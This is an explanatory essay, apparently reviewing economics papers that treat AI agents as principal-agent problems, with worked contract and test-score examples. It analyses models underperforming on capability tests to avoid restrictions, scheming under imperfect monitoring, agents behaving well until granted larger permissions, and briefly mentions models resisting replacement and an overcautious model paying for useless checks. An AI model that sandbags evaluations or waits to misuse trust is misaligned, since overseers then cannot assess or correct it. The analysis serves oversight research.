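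The paper's own method, CREDIT, rewards a model for the difference its check makes. It sets up games that look identical but have different hidden hazards, then replays each with and without the check. With the resulting instructions, Opus and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 always checked and succeeded, whichever pattern the hazards followed. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B's teams succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 3% under GEPA.

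Replaying a job, which an employer of human workers can't do, largely solves the problem of working out who contributed what. But it doesn't ensure that the agent checks only when it should. When the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, Opus paid for a check every time, even though none of its checks improved the result.

### Are all multi-agent systems principal-agent problems?

Rauba and colleagues argue for analysing any system in which one model delegates to others as a principal-agent problem, for two reasons. First, agents have private information. Each has its own prompt, tools and limited context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), and a supervisor that read everything would gain little by delegating. Second, agents may have goals of their own, as some models have shown in tests where they faced replacement. If both conditions hold, Rauba and colleagues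 argue, scheming (the covert pursuit of such goals) is a rational response to imperfect monitoring.

The first reason is convincing. The second supports a weaker conclusion, because a conflict of goals makes scheming rational only if the agent expects to gain more from scheming than it risks losing. One objection is that language models may not maximise anything. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train these models to optimise an objective, so the assumption of maximisation suits them better than it suits people. But Fable's results show that a trained model need not pursue the payoffs in front of it.

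They also consider some AI safety vocabulary unnecessary. In their view, "covert subversion", where an agent works against its principal now, is moral hazard, and "deferred subversion", where it first wins trust and acts later, is adverse selection. But deferred subversion presents the principal with both problems, because the aims an agent hides to gain access are a hidden type, and what it does with that access is a hidden action.

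Their worked example has one employee in a gold mine, whose employer pays him a bonus when he finds gold. It explains ordinary moral hazard well, but it leaves out the problem of working out whose effort produced the result when there are several agents.

### Could not, or would not?

A system that passes a difficult test must be able to do what the test requires, but one that fails may only have been unwilling, so a test score is a lower limit on ability. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on this asymmetry. In their terms, an agent can withhold a certificate of ability but can't forge one, so it can imitate a less capable agent by underperforming but can't imitate a more capable one.

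This matters when the score determines what the system may do. Suppose an owner lets an AI system pay for repairs. The right amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only the system knows it. The system aims to spend b more than that. The owner sets a spending limit L to minimize the average squared difference between the amount spent and the right amount. The system reaches the limit whenever the right amount is above L − b. In those cases the right amount averages (1 + L − b)/2, and the best limit equals that average, so L = 1 − b.

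Now suppose there are two equally common kinds of system. The weaker can't handle payments above 0.8 and overspends by 0.1. The stronger can handle any payment and overspends by 0.4. If the owner knew which one she had, she would limit the stronger to 0.6 and let the weaker spend up to 0.8.

| Policy | Limit for the weaker system | Limit for the stronger system | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
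| The owner knows which is which | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.042 |
| The owner sets the limit by test score | 0.80 | 0.80, because it underperforms on the test | 0.049 |
| One limit for both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.047 |

If she sets the limit by test score, the stronger system does better by failing the test, which leaves her worse off than if she had never tested. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with ability, she can do no better than a single limit for every system, so testing doesn't help her set limits.

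When the more capable system is the less biased one, testing lets the owner do as well as if she knew the systems' abilities. With the two biases swapped, she would allow the stronger system 0.9 and the weaker 0.6. The stronger system has no reason to fail the test, and the weaker one can't pass it.

AI companies' safety frameworks, which tie a model's release to its test scores, are schedules of this kind. If a high score brings tighter restrictions, a model whose goals require freedom of action has an incentive to score low. Bergemann and colleagues add that the model can act on this incentive without understanding it. If developers keep retraining the models they catch misbehaving, the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when nobody is checking. The asymmetry also has limits, because a system that cheats on a test can appear more capable than it is.

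### How much would a system underperform?

Tian calculates the amount in a simple case. A system of ability η chooses a performance a, which can't exceed η, and loses (η − a)²/2 by holding back. Each extra point of measured performance lowers its chance of deployment by ν. The developer uses the score with probability ω, and the system values later deployment at B from today's point of view. Holding back one more point gains it Bων and costs it η − a, so it holds back until the two are equal:

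η − a = Bων.

With B = 0.8 and ν = 0.5, the system holds back 0.4 if the score always counts and 0.2 if it counts only half the time.

A developer who knew B could add 0.4 to every score, because every system able to hold back that much does so. But B depends on the system's aims, so she is unlikely to know it. A score of 0.6 could come from a system of ability 1 that wants deployment enough to hold back 0.4, or from a system of ability 0.6 that doesn't care about deployment.

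Other agents may help the principal detect lies about ability. If agents' abilities are related, she can ask each agent what it expects the others to report and reward accurate predictions. A lie about its own ability then leads to a worse prediction. Tian shows that this can eliminate lies when there are only a few possible reports. But when an agent can change its report by any small amount h, the gain from lying is proportional to h and the penalty to h², so small enough lies still benefit the agent. Raising the penalty makes these lies smaller but never eliminates them. The method also fails if the agents agree on a common story, and it doesn't make them follow instructions afterwards.

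### Hidden ability and hidden action together

Tian points out that the principal can't achieve the first-best if either the agent's type or the agent's action stays hidden, even if the other is revealed.

The running example shows why. Suppose a thorough service costs an unskilled repairman 2 and a skilled one 1.5, a quick one costs either of them 1, and the two kinds are equally common. The owner's average profit under the best contract is:

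| | Owner sees the service | Service is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Owner knows his skill | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| Skill is hidden | 4.00 | 3.75 |

If she can see the service but doesn't know the skill, she has to pay everyone 2 for thorough work, which leaves the skilled man a rent of 0.5. If she knows the skill but can't see the service, the skilled man needs no rent, but the unskilled man gets the rent of 0.5 described earlier.

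When the man's skill and his choice of service are both hidden, the best contract pays 1.75 for a reward of 7, 0.25 for a reward of 1 and nothing for a reward of 0. Neither the skilled man nor the unskilled one gets a rent. The skilled man does the thorough service and the unskilled one does the quick one, so a reward of 1 is a sign of low skill rather than disobedience.

### Permissions in stages

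A principal can also give an agent more freedom over time. In Tian's model of staged autonomy, a system privately knows how much it values control over things like tools or computing power, and this value changes gradually. At each stage, the designer decides how much control to grant. The system then privately chooses how fully to use it, and the designer can reward fuller use only up to a limit.

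A system that values control highly can pretend to value it less to get it on better terms. To discourage this, the designer at first gives less control than is efficient to every system except those that claim the highest value. She can relax this restriction as the system's original private knowledge goes out of date. The table applies Tian's formulas to a system whose value happens to stay in the middle of the initial range, assuming that half of any initial difference in value carries over to the next stage.

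| Stage | Control if nothing is hidden | Only its value is hidden | Only its action is hidden | Both are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Much later | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The loss from the hidden value halves at every stage, but waiting never removes the loss from the hidden action. In this example, control stays permanently below the first-best level because the designer can't reward the system enough for using more control well.

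This argument for stages depends on the designer wanting to spend less on rewarding the agent, not on learning from a track record. It therefore applies better to a company selling AI services than to a model whose rewards cost nothing.

Future permissions can also serve as the reward. Tian considers two agents competing for one later deployment, where each agent's chance of winning is 1/2 plus μ times its lead in performance. If performance a has disutility a²/2 and deployment has present value B, both choose a = Bμ. With B = 2 and μ = 0.4, each performs at 0.8 without immediate payment. Unlike the repairmen's shared output, this contest requires the principal to measure each agent separately. It also gives each agent as much reason to lower its rival's measured performance as to raise its own.

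Neither use of stages reveals an agent with bad aims that is willing to wait. Suppose misusing a small permission now is worth 1 to the agent, misusing a larger one two stages later is worth 10, and each stage of delay reduces a gain by a tenth. Waiting is worth 8.1, so the agent behaves perfectly until it gets the larger permission. Its early record is the same as a trustworthy agent's, so the principal can't use it to tell which one she has. Stages protect her from such an agent only by limiting the harm it can do at each stage.

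### An agent with a different picture of the world

An agent may be able and willing but wrong about what its actions achieve. Under the bonus of 3 for a reward of 7, the repairman does the thorough service only if he thinks it raises the chance of that reward by at least a third. Otherwise he does the quick one, and the owner may think he is lazy. A bigger bonus would change his choice, but showing him the records of past services might too, and would cost her nothing.

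*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows how the world works and an agent who has a different model of it. The agent chooses actions over several steps, and its pay depends on how the situation changes at each step. The principal looks for the contract that has the lowest expected cost under the true probabilities and still makes the agent prefer the right action under its own model.

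An agent's mistaken beliefs can benefit the owner. Suppose the repairman thinks a thorough service produces a reward of 7 in 95% of cases, when the true figure is 83%. A bonus of 1/0.45, or about 2.22, is then enough to make him thorough. He expects to gain 0.11 but loses 0.15 on average, and the owner keeps 4.15. This is more than the first-best value of 4, the most she could get from an agent who correctly judged whether to accept the contract. If he thinks the chance is only 60%, she would have to offer a bonus of 10 to make him thorough, so she does better to settle for the quick service.

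In 20 simulations with random rewards and costs, Yılmaz and colleagues found a similar pattern. The principal promised more to an agent with a different model than to one that shared hers, but she paid less and earned more. The agent overestimated what it would get. But their agent never learns from its pay, and a repairman who kept accounts would eventually notice the loss.

The principal can try to learn the agent's model. In further simulations, she started with about 300 candidate models and watched the agent over 200 episodes. She could learn about the agent's beliefs only from its choices, because the true probabilities determined how the world responded to them. When the candidates included the right model and each episode had three steps, her beliefs settled on that model. With one step per episode, they sometimes didn't, because the agent rarely or never reached some situations.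 When the candidates didn't include the right model, several wrong ones remained plausible.

All of this assumes that the owner sees every action, and Yılmaz and colleagues leave hidden actions to future work. If she saw only the rewards, she would have to use the same evidence to work out both what the repairman did and what he believed. From a run of poor results after she offers the bonus of 3, she could tell that he is probably doing the quick service, but not whether he finds thorough work more of a burden than she thought or doubts that it makes a difference.
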